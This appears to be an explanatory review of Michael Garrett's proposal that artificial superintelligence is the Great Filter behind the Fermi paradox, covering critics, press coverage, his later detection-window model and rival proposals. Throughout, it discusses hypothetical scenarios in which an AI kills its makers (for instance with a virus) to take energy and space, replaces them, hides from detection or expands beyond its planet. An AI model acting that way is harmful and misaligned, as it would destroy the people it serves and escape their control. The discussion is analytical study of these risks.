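The proposal to use outposts as test sites has the same problem, because an isolated outpost is a safe place to study a dangerous AI only if the AI cannot leave.

Garrett's argument therefore needs an ASI that can reach other planets but does not spread to other stars. If it cannot reach other planets, settling them protects its makers, and any species that does so in time can go on to fill the Galaxy. An ASI that can reach them makes settlement little protection, but it has also begun its own expansion. It might still stop at the edge of its planetary system, since the trip to Mars is vastly shorter than the trip to another star. But the paper gives no motive for stopping there, and an ASI that killed its makers for energy and space would find far more of both beyond that system.

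### Published responses

Wilman and colleagues give the fullest assessment by other astronomers in their conference paper. They agree that ASI could threaten humanity's existence within a few centuries, but find the implications for the Great Filter and the Fermi paradox "less clear-cut". They make two objections.

The first is that other self-inflicted threats, alone or in combination, could have much the same result. The Drake equation accounts for when a civilization falls silent but not for the cause, so nuclear war, engineered plagues or ecological collapse after 200 years would all give N = 2. Even if astronomers could measure L and found it to be 200 years, they would not know whether AI was responsible.

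Their second objection is that the machines might survive. Many researchers expect any aliens we find to be post-biological, since ASI may develop quickly, some habitable planets are billions of years older than Earth, and machines would cope better than living things with long interstellar voyages. Garrett's conclusion requires that such an ASI also be a danger to itself, or to ASIs from other planets, which the critics call a "more speculative matter".

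Wilman and colleagues also report that AI's energy needs are growing by 26–36% a year. If an ASI took over humanity's entire energy supply and kept growing at that rate, it would need the Sun's whole output after 100 to 130 years. No planet could support this, so the ASI would have to stop growing or move into space. Such growth could make a machine civilization conspicuous almost as quickly as Garrett expects its makers to disappear.

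They suggest that if building ASI takes a major leap beyond present technology, then finding signs of ASI with no signs of life nearby would be evidence of a late filter of the kind Garrett describes. The discovery would support his fear about AI, since it would suggest that machines tend to outlive their makers. But it would weaken his explanation for the Great Silence, because it would end that silence, at least in part, and because an ASI visible from Earth would have got through the filter that Hanson defined.

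Paul Gilster, who writes the blog Centauri Dreams, objected in October 2024 that the activities of machines that replace biological civilizations should also show up in searches for technosignatures. He accepted that a window of 100 to 200 years might apply to the biological civilizations themselves. He also questioned Garrett's claim that all technical civilizations will probably misjudge the effects of AI, because the word "probable" seemed to him to reflect a purely human outlook. Gilster still took the danger seriously and wanted a strong space program as insurance.

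Some of his readers went further. One, writing as Eniac, argued that AI makes the Fermi paradox worse, because a spacefaring intelligence would spread into the Galaxy whether or not its makers survived. Another thought it illogical that ASI would help its makers explore space but never explore it for itself. A third replied to Eniac that such an expansion might not have reached us yet. Eniac answered that covering the Galaxy would take only a few hundred thousand years, and that billions of years have passed without such an expansion.

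Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University, is more sympathetic. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, he agrees that an ASI acting in the physical world could compete with humans for resources, and that this leaves only a short time to develop space technology. He proposes self-replicating machines, which would let space industry grow exponentially. But he points out that if the filter comes after a civilization has self-replicating probes, it no longer matters for the Fermi paradox, because the probes will carry on without their makers.

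Ellery thinks humanity could have self-replicating technology within about a century of inventing radio. If that is typical, many civilizations would have it before Garrett's 100-to-200-year window or early in it. They would still need a way to reach other stars, which Ellery expects within about 50 years. He adds that self-replicating probes would need capable AI, so the AI that is supposed to end a civilization would also help make it visible. Ivliev likewise accepts the danger but finds it hard to see why a civilization that had mastered AI and automated industry would not send out at least quiet probes.

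Garrett's next paper on the subject, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), keeps the equation N = 0.01 × lifetime but attributes the silence to civilizations advancing beyond detectable technology, rather than to their destruction as in the 2024 paper.

### The call for regulation

Garrett ends by recommending that humanity quickly establish strict global rules for AI and put more effort into settling other planets. In The Conversation, he is particularly concerned about military AI, which governments are reluctant to restrict because of the advantages it gives them.

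Garrett calls effective regulation of AI "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". Countries have different priorities, and some would be tempted to cheat. AI researchers are spread across the world and across almost every field, so rules would be hard to enforce, and new developments would probably overtake them. Yet he also writes that the survival of consciousness in the universe may depend on effective regulation. He cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes superintelligent machines as non-conscious. If Harari is right, consciousness would not survive in machines that outlasted their makers, even if they filled the Galaxy.

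This last concern does not depend on the Great Filter. An ASI that killed everyone on Earth would be just as great a disaster for humanity if it then filled the Galaxy with machines, or if no other civilization had ever existed. Garrett's Earth-based reasons for regulation, such as the speed of automated weapons and the possibility that systems will redesign themselves, would be equally good if nobody had ever searched for alien signals.

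We would expect a silent sky if AI destroys every civilization within 200 years, but also if plagues do, if civilizations last several thousand years, or if life hardly ever begins. The silence therefore gives no particular reason to think AI is more dangerous than it already seemed.

Taken at face value, his figures would count against his advice. About 100 million civilizations would have come before us in the Galaxy, and each could have taken the same silent sky as a warning. If only one in a thousand had responded with strict controls on AI, that would be 100,000 attempts, none of which led to a civilization that lasted and spread. Unless no others tried, or those that succeeded chose to live quietly, these failures suggest that regulation almost never works. Garrett's recommendation is easier to defend if the filter lies in the past, because then there would not have been all these failed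 attempts.

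## How other writers and the press have made the claim

Garrett's paper is the best-known version of the claim that AI is the Great Filter, but shorter versions go back at least to 2015, and one part of the argument goes back to 1988. Few of the writers of these shorter versions considered what the AI would do after its makers were gone. Many of the writers who later reported on Bailey and Garrett also omitted this question, and a few attributed things to Garrett that he had not written.

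### Versions from 1988 to 2022

The astronomer Rudolf Albrecht (1988), in *On the Interrelation between Technology and Evolution*, assumed that human motives come from evolution. On that view, technology has been useful because it extended the space in which people can live. But he expected technology and knowledge to outgrow what humans can handle and become separate from them, which would make the evolutionary goals obsolete.

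Ivliev, who thanks Albrecht for discussions of the subject, gives a fuller account of the chapter. In that account, technology lets humans gather information about their environment without encoding it in their genes, but that knowledge can exceed what any individual understands or controls. Computers and AI become central to expansion into space, and humans risk becoming passengers. Albrecht did not expect a repeat of the conquistadors or the American frontier, because the technology needed for space travel could change people's reasons for going.

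Nobody has to die in this scenario, and the AI continues to operate. The scenario might help explain the silence if machines stopped expanding because they had no evolved urge to do so. But humans can be passengers only if the machines travel, and having passengers would not make the machines any less visible.

Sam Altman wrote in one sentence of a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that one of his four favorite explanations for the Fermi paradox was that biological intelligence always ends up creating machine intelligence, which wipes out biological life and then "for some reason" makes itself undetectable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* dates the post to February 2015, before Altman started OpenAI.

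That last step would answer the visibility objection, but Altman gives no argument for it, and the rest of his post makes it harder to accept. He thinks a machine would most likely kill people out of indifference, because the resources they consume could be useful for almost any goal. He also thinks someone will probably give a program the goal "survive and reproduce". Machines that multiply and gather resources should become easier to see. Altman ranks superhuman AI above engineered viruses as a threat partly because a virus is unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe". An AI could do that only if it could travel through space.

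Altman doesn't say why the machine would hide, but a machine with the goal of survival might do so if it faced a threat such as the hunters in Bailey's closing scenario. Hiding would limit how much energy it could use, however, because waste heat could give away a machine that used much of the energy around it.

Michael Timothy Bennett's 2021 paper, *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, is relevant here mainly because Garrett cites it, together with Bailey's paper, for the proposal that AI is a Great Filter and an explanation for the Fermi paradox. Bennett's paper offers a different explanation for the paradox. The preprint of Garrett's paper has two references numbered 18, so the citation could be a slip, but the other is a standard AI textbook that he uses to define AI.

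Bennett assumes that a nonhuman intelligence exists in our region of space and emits signals, perhaps by radio, without trying to contact us or hide. He gives two reasons why we might miss these signals. The first is that we might not understand them. We infer what others intend by working out which goals would explain their behavior, and this succeeds only if they have drives and experiences similar to ours. People also filter out information that has no bearing on their own drives, so we might not even recognize an alien signal as a signal.

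His second reason is that a perfectly compressed message looks random to anyone without the decoder. A message is perfectly compressed when its encoding, including the instructions for decoding it, is as short as possible. That minimum length is called the message's Kolmogorov complexity. No pattern remains in such an encoding, because the sender could use any pattern to shorten it further. A million repetitions of "01" can be shortened to a one-line instruction, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly cannot be shortened much.

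The aliens in this account are alive and communicating. Bennett uses AI as a comparison. He expects a superintelligent AI on Earth to favor compressed representations because they make better predictions, so its reasons might be as unreadable to us as an alien broadcast. He suggests that people may have to impair such an AI's thinking to keep it understandable and under control. He mentions the destruction of humanity only in a parenthesis, as an example of what incomprehensible information might imply.

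Compression also explains only part of the silence. Searches for signals confined to a narrow range of frequencies would miss a compressed signal, which looks like noise, but the signal would still carry energy. Croft's radio survey looked for any unexplained steady emission from nearby stars, so it could have detected such a signal if it were strong enough. Compression would not hide a civilization's waste heat either.

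Jiang, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding the “Great Filter”*, treat AI as one of five dangers, alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, and climate change. They assume that AI could arrive once hardware matches the structural complexity of the human brain, which has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. They treat a transistor as roughly comparable to one of these connections, and a microprocessor in 2022 had up to about 10¹⁰ transistors. Closing this 10,000-fold gap would take about 13 doublings, or about 27 years if the number of transistors doubles every two years. But the comparison uses a single chip, and 10,000 such chips working together already have 10¹⁴ transistors.

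Jiang and colleagues want researchers to model the risk in advance, because evidence about how an AI behaves toward humans may come too late to help. They leave open whether AI would be "benign or otherwise", which they say depends on the character of Earth's first high-tech species, humans. They do not discuss what a hostile AI would do after destroying humanity. This omission matters more for AI than for their other four dangers, such as an asteroid or a warming climate, because a hostile AI could survive us and build starships.

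They also believe that a civilization would be nearly safe from any Great Filter once it reached Type I on the Kardashev scale, which roughly means using all the energy available on its planet. This is plausible for asteroids, which such a civilization could probably deflect, but much less so for AI, because more energy would also allow more powerful AI.

### Coverage of Bailey and Garrett

Noor Al-Sibai reported on Bailey's paper for the technology site Futurism in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying “Great Filter”*. Her headline keeps his caution, but her opening sentence combines "it may be" with the idea that civilizations "inevitably get wiped out". She mentions that destructive AIs might still be in space after eliminating their creators and repeats Bailey's warning against signaling to them, but she does not ask why astronomers have seen no trace of them.

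Al-Sibai also quotes Bailey's view that finding an alien AI, with no sign of an earlier biological intelligence, would "move the needle" toward his hypothesis. Such a discovery would also end the silence that the hypothesis is meant to explain, as would the similar discovery that Wilman and colleagues imagined for Garrett's filter.

Reports on Garrett's paper were circulating by mid-April 2024, often as copies of the same text. Evan Gough wrote *Does the Rise of AI Explain the Great Silence in the Universe?* for Universe Today, ScienceAlert republished it, and a reader shared ScienceAlert's copy on Slashdot.

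Gough quotes Garrett at length and presents the claim as an idea to explore. He adds other ways an ASI might get rid of its makers, such as disrupting food production or causing a nuclear meltdown. He also extends Garrett's proposed refuge from several planets to "multiple planets around multiple stars", but a species that had settled several star systems would already have begun the expansion that the filter is supposed to prevent. Gough does not say what happens to the ASI or mention Garrett's remark that machine civilizations could spread throughout the Galaxy.

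Garrett himself left out that remark when he summarized his paper for The Conversation. He worded his claims cautiously, writing that ASI "could be" the filter and that many civilizations "could falter". But the only catastrophe he described in detail was a war between autonomous systems, in which the AIs perish too. He did not mention the ASI that kills its makers with a virus and survives, so readers had little reason to wonder where the surviving machines were. He also wrote that the Galaxy would hold "only a handful" of civilizations at a time, although his equation and the 80-year lifetime in the article give fewer than one.

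Phys.org republished the article in May 2024 as *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, with labels including "fact-checked" and "peer-reviewed publication". The peer-reviewed paper estimates that civilizations last 100 to 200 years, but the article gives less than 100.

EarthSky turned the headline into a question, *Is AI to blame for our failure to find alien civilizations?*, and its editors made at least one of Garrett's statements more cautious. Garrett had described AI "making much more rapid progress" than our ability to control it or settle the Solar System, which they changed to say that AI "could make" such progress.

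A report in Science Times (2024) shows the opposite change. Its writer says that humanity "may face" a Great Filter of its own making, but that other civilizations "have faced and failed to withstand" it. The writer hedges only the claim about humans, although nobody has evidence that the other civilizations existed.

Sam Jeans went further in DailyAI's *A new thesis for the Fermi Paradox* (August 2024), attributing to Garrett a passage in which the rise of AI "inevitably leads to the extinction of biological intelligence" and silicon-based life takes over. Those words are in neither Garrett's paper nor his article for The Conversation. Jeans also lists merging with AI as one of the outcomes in Garrett's hypothesis, but Garrett considered a merger unlikely.

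Yet Jeans raises the visibility objection, asking why an AI able to replace its makers would stop there. He suggests that AIs may retreat into virtual worlds, use technology we cannot recognize, avoid interfering with younger civilizations, or act so slowly that we mistake a pause for silence. He adds that we might be living in a simulation whose designers left out the aliens. A simulation would make the visible sky unreliable as evidence. Each of the other answers needs to hold for nearly every AI, and Jeans does not explain why it would.

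For the first answer, Jeans draws on the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that machine intelligences might lead "quiet, contemplative lives". Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio developed the idea in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argued that machines would evolve without natural selection and so need not be aggressive or expansionist. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* questions that assumption. If machines copy themselves and the copies differ, those that spread will tend to outnumber those that stay put, which is natural selection even if nothing biological is involved.

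Gilster followed with a commentary on Centauri Dreams in October 2024. He quoted in full the passage on machine civilizations that Gough and Garrett's own article had left out, and he also raised the objection. The first commenter asked what it would mean for the rest of the Galaxy if just one ASI had survived the collapse of its makers.

### Renewed reports in 2026

In June 2026, the French site Techno-Science.net presented Garrett's two-year-old idea as new. The article, *Pourquoi le silence des extraterrestres pourrait être dû à l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), cites only Garrett's paper. Its writer, who signs as Adrien, says that a team of researchers modeled technological civilizations over billions of years and that their simulations point to AI. Garrett was the sole author and ran no simulations. Adrien also says the researchers call the catastrophe the "fatal technological singularity"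 and give a limit of a few thousand years, but neither the term nor the limit is in the paper. The article is also available in English, German, Spanish and Portuguese.

In Adrien's version, the AI uses up all available resources and wipes out organic life. Signs of this would be visible from Earth, but so briefly that we would be unlikely to see them. He does not explain why the AI would stop.

Adrien's scenario doesn't require AIs to be visible for only a short time if each stays at one star. At Garrett's rate of one new civilization per century, if each AI enclosed a star for a million years, there would be about 10,000 of them in the Galaxy at any time. The search for Dyson spheres around nearby stars hasn't ruled out numbers up to about 60,000. But the scenario doesn't explain why an AI that consumes everything within reach would leave the neighboring stars alone.

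The table compares six of these pieces.

| Piece | Does "could" become "does"? | What becomes of the AI | Visibility objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Sibai on Bailey | Partly: "inevitably" follows "may be" | May linger in space | Absent |
| Universe Today | No | Not discussed | Absent |
| The Conversation | No | Dies with its makers in a war | Absent |
| DailyAI | Yes, in the words attributed to Garrett | Replaces its makers and might colonize space | Raised, with possible answers |
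| Centauri Dreams | No | Might explore other stars | Raised |
| *Pourquoi le silence des extraterrestres pourrait être dû à l'intelligence artificielle* | No, but invented simulations support it | Consumes all resources, then apparently fades from view | Absent, though it describes visible signs |

Most of these writers kept "could" or an equivalent. The more serious changes were to how they described the evidence and the fate of the machines. A reader could miss both changes because the wording was still cautious.

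Later that summer, some headlines about AI and the Fermi paradox concerned a different paper, by Ivliev. Universe Today covered it on 29 June in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. Live Science reposted the report on 5 July as *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, with an introduction suggesting that aliens may have "outsourced cosmic exploration to superintelligent AI". Ivliev does expect advanced civilizations to explore in roughly this way, but he thinks a more likely explanation for the silence is that no old, stable civilization close enough to reach the Sun ever advanced to that stage.

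## Michael Garrett's later papers: machine civilizations become undetectable

In his 2024 paper, Garrett wrote that an ASI could kill its makers with a virus and keep running, but he did not explain why astronomers see no such machines. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, from September 2025, he suggested that machine civilizations may last for a very long time but advance so quickly that human instruments can detect them for only a few decades. The Galaxy could then contain a great many of them and still look empty. Garrett (2026) restated the model that July in *SETI's blind spot*, a four-page paper for the proceedings of an International Astronomical Union symposium.

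### The detection window

The idea goes back to Carl Sagan, who argued in *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973) that civilizations far ahead of us will use technologies and laws of nature unknown to us, and will probably have little interest in talking to us. He estimated that if this "communication horizon" lies about 1,000 years in our future, only about one technical civilization in 10,000 is accessible to us, and the nearest of these is typically some 10,000 light years away.

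Garrett replaces Sagan's fixed 1,000 years with a period that depends on how fast technology advances. He describes a civilization's technology by a single number, K, which grows exponentially with time t:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(αt)

K₀ is the starting level and α is the growth rate per year. Astronomers on Earth can detect the civilization only while K lies between two limits. Below K_min, its signals are too weak to notice across interstellar distances. Above K_max, it may use physics or ways of communicating that our surveys cannot register. Setting K(t) equal to each limit and solving for t gives the times at which the civilization enters and leaves the detectable range:

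t₁ = ln(K_min / K₀) / α

t₂ = ln(K_max / K₀) / α

The detection window, τ_d, is the difference between them. K₀ cancels out:

τ_d = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

If technology doubles every D years, α in the formula is ln 2 / D, and the window is D times the number of doublings between K_min and K_max. Garrett assumes that K_max is a million times K_min, which is about 20 doublings. The last column of the table uses his 2024 equation, N = 0.01 L, with τ_d in place of L.

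| Growth | Doubling time | α per year | Detection window | Detectable civilizations in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 years | 0.007 | About 2,000 years | 20 |
| Moderate | 25 years | 0.03 | About 500 years | 5 |
| Rapid, driven by AI | 5 years | 0.14 | About 100 years | 1 |
| Post-biological | About 8 months or less | 1 or more | Under 20 years | 0.14 or fewer |

Garrett bases the first two doubling times on Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge grew before 1900 and around 1950. The five-year figure is his own judgment. AI models improve faster than that and many other technologies improve more slowly, but he expects AI to speed up the others. The last row describes machines that redesign themselves, limited only by resources and the laws of physics. At that rate, the Galaxy would contain a detectable civilization only about a seventh of the time.

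He also treats α = 1 as the point where growth becomes truly exponential, and describes growth well below it as essentially linear. But α is a rate per year, so a value of 1 has no special meaning. Growth at 0.007 a year is also exponential, and multiplies technology by a million in 2,000 years.

### From destruction to transcendence

In 2025, Garrett again estimates that we could detect one or two civilizations, using the same optimistic values for astronomy and biology and the same 100 to 200 years as in 2024. In the 2024 paper, those years were the lifetime of a civilization that AI destroys, but now they are a short phase in the life of a civilization that might "endure for eons".

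If one new civilization arises per century, about 100 million have arisen in the Galaxy. According to the 2024 paper, nearly all of them are dead, but according to the 2025 paper, most could still exist, with only one or two detectable at a time. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with explanations based on rarity or self-destruction. Hanson's definition allows for such a filter because it would prevent visible expansion, even though civilizations could survive it.

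Garrett does not withdraw the earlier claim. He cites his 2024 paper once, alongside Bailey's paper and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, when he considers that humans may fail to control AI. In the 2024 paper, he wrote that this failure could destroy both the machines and their makers. He now thinks it could produce a post-biological civilization that keeps evolving and expanding on its own. He leaves the fate of the makers open. He ends the paper by asking whether human intelligence will still be around to see alien life discovered, and suggests that "it will be our intelligent machines, searching for theirs".

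The two papers can therefore be combined into one account, in which AI replaces its makers and then becomes undetectable. Sam Altman suggested this in a sentence in 2015 without giving a reason, and rapid technological growth could be the reason. It would also explain why we do not see the machines, a question Gilster raised on Centauri Dreams about the 2024 paper.

However, in the combined account, the Great Silence, which Garrett offered as evidence that AI destroys civilizations, no longer supports that claim. If machine civilizations are undetectable, the sky would look the same whether they killed their makers, merged with them or served them. The 2025 paper contains no new call to regulate AI, and its recommendations are for astronomers.

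### Where the upper limit comes from

Garrett bases K_max on what he considers a reasonable estimate, that a technology improves by a factor of a million between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. He does not derive it from anything known about instruments or physics. That estimate describes one technology, such as radio broadcasting, but K stands for the technology of a whole civilization. A civilization disappears only if everything it does becomes undetectable and it also stops using, or removes, whatever we could have detected before.

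He points out that the exact ratio matters little. If K_max were 10¹⁵ times K_min instead of a million times, the window would be only 2.5 times as long. The result still assumes that there is an upper limit. If a sign of technology remains detectable however advanced its makers become, K_max is infinite, and so is the window in the formula. In practice, the sign would be detectable for as long as it lasted.

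The formula also describes only the period of growth, which cannot last. A technology whose performance doubled every year would improve by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a century. Garrett accepts that exponential growth may hold only until a civilization reaches physical limits in every field. A machine civilization that survived for 10 million years would spend nearly all that time at those limits. His proposal can therefore explain why the Galaxy looks empty only if such a civilization is undetectable at those limits, however quickly it reached them.

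K_max also depends on human instruments, which are improving. If older civilizations have stopped advancing at the limits of physics and human technology begins to double every year, even a 10³⁰-fold gap would close in about a century. Garrett likewise expects rapid growth to improve our chances of detecting another civilization. His model therefore implies that, unless the machines are hiding, we should detect one fairly soon after we build self-improving AI.

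### Heat and large structures

Because many signals may be brief, Garrett wants astronomers to look for waste heat and megastructures such as Dyson spheres. These depend on basic principles like the conservation of energy, so he expects them to be detectable whatever technology their builders use, and to last for millions of years. His short window of detectability therefore applies only to signs that a civilization gives up as it advances, such as powerful radio broadcasts.

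Brian Koberlein misses this distinction in his Universe Today article *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink*. He imagines a civilization 100 light years away that becomes essentially invisible when it switches from radio to neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. He concludes that if civilizations are detectable for only a decade or two, we have practically no chance of finding one. But a civilization that used enough energy would still glow in the infrared, however it sent its messages.

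Fast growth could even make a civilization easier to see. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and a Type II civilization would use about 10²⁶. If energy use doubled every year along with technology, a civilization that started at our level would pass Garrett's upper limit after 20 years and reach Type II after about 42. Infrared astronomers could then find it, 22 years after radio astronomers lost it.

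Energy use does not have to grow as fast as technology advances, and Garrett notes that waste heat limits how much energy a civilization can use on a planet. But to remain undetected, machines that had moved into space would have to keep improving for a very long time without ever using energy on a large scale.

If new civilizations arise at Garrett's rate, searches have not ruled out that each one encloses a single star for a few million years. A civilization that kept enclosing more stars would be much easier to detect, and the infrared surveys have found no galaxy in which a large share of the stars is enclosed.

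In 2024 Garrett argued that the lack of Type II and Type III civilizations supports a filter that stops civilizations within a few centuries. If the machines survive, he needs another reason why they build nothing on that scale. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, he mentions that civilizations might move into virtual environments, cloak their emissions or choose to leave few traces. Any of these might be true of some machines, but none follows from exponential growth.

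### The example of human radio

Garrett's main evidence that civilizations become undetectable is the change in Earth's radio emission. In less than 50 years, humanity went from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of mobile devices, whose signals are weak, directional and spread over many frequencies. He argues that if other civilizations do the same, their signals could be detectable for only a short time before better technology replaces them.

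Garrett (2026) weakens this example in his next study of the subject, *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*. He argues that the combined output of all these weak transmitters would be detectable as a faint, steady radio source beside a star. He assumes this leakage increases in proportion to the energy a civilization uses, and estimates that a civilization would become a thousand times brighter as it advanced from our level to Type I, reaching about 400,000 watts per hertz.

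Garrett does not think the same scaling can be extended to Type II civilizations. But if such a civilization lost even a minute fraction of its energy as radio waves, he expects it to be a "bright and persistent" source, and he thinks deep surveys could rule out such sources in the nearby part of the Galaxy. The more advanced civilization would then be easier to find, so the May 2026 paper supports the visibility objection more than it supports the model he restated two months later.

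### Machines that come here

The detection window applies to signals and structures that astronomers observe from a distance, not to machines that travel to the Solar System. Garrett still thinks that post-biological civilizations might expand, and if tens of millions of them have survived, most have had ample time to reach the Solar System.

Garrett touches on this only once, when he includes the Solar System among the places to examine for anomalies. One could extend his argument to suggest that the machines are already here in a form we cannot recognize. Nobody has searched thoroughly enough to exclude small probes, but the planets, the asteroids and the Sun's light all appear untouched. Advanced technology might make a machine hard to recognize, but it does not explain why every machine that came here would have left so much matter and energy unused.

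### Plateaus and lasting beacons

Garrett acknowledges that the window could be much longer. A civilization might keep old equipment because replacing it is expensive, ban some technologies for safety, or have to start again after a natural disaster. An advanced AI might also improve its radio beacons instead of abandoning them, since narrow-band signals remain efficient at any level of technology.

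Garrett expects α to vary widely between civilizations and points out that searches are more likely to find the slow growers. Suppose one civilization in ten grows slowly and is detectable for 2,000 years, and the other nine are detectable for 100 years each. The average is then 290 years, and slow growers make up 69% of the civilizations we could detect.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, makes nearly the opposite assumption about growth. He applies a principle of "radical mundanity" and favors a Galaxy with a modest number of civilizations, none with very advanced technology. In Garrett's formula, a civilization that stopped advancing below K_max would stay detectable for as long as it survived. Corbet therefore cannot rely on a short period of detectability, but he has less trouble with the visibility objection because he does not assume machines of almost unlimited ability.

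The most serious exception Garrett allows is a beacon or other device that keeps running long after its makers have moved on. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Amedeo Balbi and Milan Ćirković illustrate this with the Egyptian pyramids, which still stand although people no longer want to build them.

Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures scattered within 1,000 light years of Earth. They gave each a random starting date in the Galaxy's history and a duration of up to a billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then kept only those whose light would be passing Earth now, which eliminated almost all the short-lived ones. A signal that lasts 100 years forms a shell 100 light years thick that sweeps past Earth once, whereas the light of a million-year signal can fill the Galaxy.

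At Garrett's rate of one new civilization per century, if one in a thousand left a beacon that ran for a million years, about ten beacons would be running now, compared with about one civilization in its 100-year window. Long-lived beacons may be rarer than this because they need power. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) argues that if a sign consumes more energy the longer it lasts, long-lived signs should be less common than short-lived ones. But a million-year beacon lasts 10,000 times as long as a 100-year window, so there would be fewer beacons than civilizations in their windows at any moment only if fewer than one civilization in 10,000 left a beacon.

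Garrett replies that if lasting beacons existed, we might expect to have detected them already. The visibility objection rests on the same reasoning, which applies equally to lasting machines that use a lot of energy.

### What Garrett wants astronomers to search for

Garrett recommends wide surveys that assume as little as possible about alien technology. Software trained on many kinds of observations of natural objects would pick out whatever does not fit. He suggests looking for artificial neutrinos and gravitational waves as well as heat, megastructures and broadband radio leakage. A civilization would need enormous energy to generate gravitational waves, but matter does not block them, and the strain that detectors measure is inversely proportional to distance rather than to its square.

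The search for radio leakage is the most developed part of the plan. A wide survey would first find faint sources near stars, and radio telescopes linked across the world would then examine each one. According to Garrett, artificial leakage should come from a very small area, move across the sky with a nearby star and have almost no polarization. It should also have gaps or sharp edges in its spectrum, where an atmosphere absorbs it or regulations forbid transmission, and its strength might vary as the planet turns.

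This kind of search can use very long exposures, because the motion of the planet hardly affects a signal spread over so many frequencies. Garrett calculates that existing telescopes could detect a Type I civilization 33 light years away in about 10 hours. The full Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio observatory, could detect one about 330 light years away in 1,000 hours.

Croft took up the suggestion with his survey of nearby stars. He found one apparent steady source among the stars where he could have recognized a transmitter, compared with the 1.3 expected by chance alone. He concluded that fewer than about one in 6,700 of the suitable Sun-like and somewhat hotter or cooler stars has a steady transmitter above 10⁹ watts per hertz. His typical limit for a single star is still about 1,000 times too high to detect the leakage Garrett expects from a Type I civilization.

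## Proposals in which machines stay home, spread quietly or stop working

In Garrett's later papers, the machines survive but human instruments do not detect them. Four other authors explain the absence of alien machines differently, and the latest versions of their proposals all date from 2026. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov argued in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* on 5 May that AI would take over a civilization's strategic decisions and reject expansion through the Galaxy. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2026), Vallstrom expects superintelligent AIs to cooperate and to gain little from more resources. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026), Dougan proposes that populations shrink to nothing and that their machines then stop. Ivliev thinks that machines would spread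 quietly, but that no civilization able to send them ever arose within reach of the Solar System.

None of the four needs an AI that kills its makers, and only Dougan makes extinction the usual end of a civilization.

| Proposal | What happens to the civilization | What happens to the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Popov | Continues, with AI guiding its decisions | Stay at or near home |
| Vallstrom | Gradually gives way to the AIs it built | Continue, with little reason to settle a whole galaxy |
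| Dougan | Dies out because it has too few children | Stop once nobody needs them |
| Ivliev | Never arises or fails early; the rare success continues | Spread quietly if the civilization succeeds |

### AI that rejects expansion

Popov's title translates as "AI rationality as an explanation of the Fermi paradox". According to Ivliev, Popov argues that a civilization becomes too complex for its members to steer, so it hands more of its strategic decisions to AI. The AI makes those decisions more rational, so large-scale expansion loses its appeal if its main motives were prestige, romance and the like.

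Some of the history of spaceflight fits this. The United States paid for the Apollo landings largely to beat the Soviet Union, and it ended them in 1972, after it had won. But five probes built mainly to study the outer planets and Pluto are now on course out of the Solar System, so machines can leave for other stars as a by-product of ordinary science.

Popov's proposal has a clear advantage over most stories of destruction because it offers a single cause that could act on every civilization and leaves no rogue machines to explain, since the AI itself holds expansion back. Its weak point is the word "rational". Rationality concerns how well an agent pursues its goals, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows a highly intelligent agent to have almost any goal. If a civilization wanted copies of its libraries around a hundred stars, a rational AI would help send them.

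The order of events also matters, because a civilization that launched self-replicating probes for prestige before it handed its decisions to AI could not easily call them back.

Milan Ćirković had earlier made a related case for civilizations that stay at home, described in Centauri Dreams (2008). Advanced nanotechnology might let a civilization use its local resources so efficiently that it had little reason to expand beyond a few neighboring systems. Ćirković assumed it would still use observatories and tiny interstellar probes to watch the rest of the Galaxy, for research and out of prudence. The article compares this to the ancient Greek city-states, which kept networks of agents abroad. A civilization could therefore give up empire, as Popov expects, and still have machines around distant stars.

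### Cooperative AIs with little to gain

Vallstrom starts from the view that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation. He imagines four equally able foragers, two who share and two who do not. In each pair, one brings home a large haul and the other finds nothing. In the sharing pair, the successful forager gives away food that would have done her little good, and her partner survives. When their luck reverses, the partner feeds her. In the other pair, the forager who kept everything later has a bad spell too and starves.

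In Vallstrom's argument, sharing works because the last part of a large haul is worth little to the person who has it. He therefore expects cooperation to grow with wealth, and cites falling homicide rates and the rising political power of women as evidence. He also cites experiments in which people give away a smaller share, or lie more readily, as the sums at stake grow, so a given sum should tempt a rich person less. He expects AIs to come under the same pressure if they meet the conditions for evolution, and thinks old societies could eventually give way to superintelligent AIs, which would be fitter.

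His explanation of the Fermi paradox depends mostly on diminishing returns. He defines a benefit as having diminishing returns if it grows more slowly than every root of the resources used (square root, cube root and so on). Logarithms meet this condition, and he reports studies in which human well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If an AI's benefit rose with the logarithm of the number of stars it had, going from one star to two would be worth as much to it as going from 50 billion to 100 billion.

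That gives an AI good reason to stop short of a whole galaxy, but little reason to stay home. If x stars are worth ln x, one more star adds about 1/x, so the AI should keep expanding until that gain is smaller than the value it gives up to take the next star. If it gives up 0.001 per star, in the same units, it would stop at about 1,000 stars. Garrett's rate implies 100 million civilizations. If each had taken 1,000 stars and kept them, together they would have needed all 100 billion stars in the galaxy.

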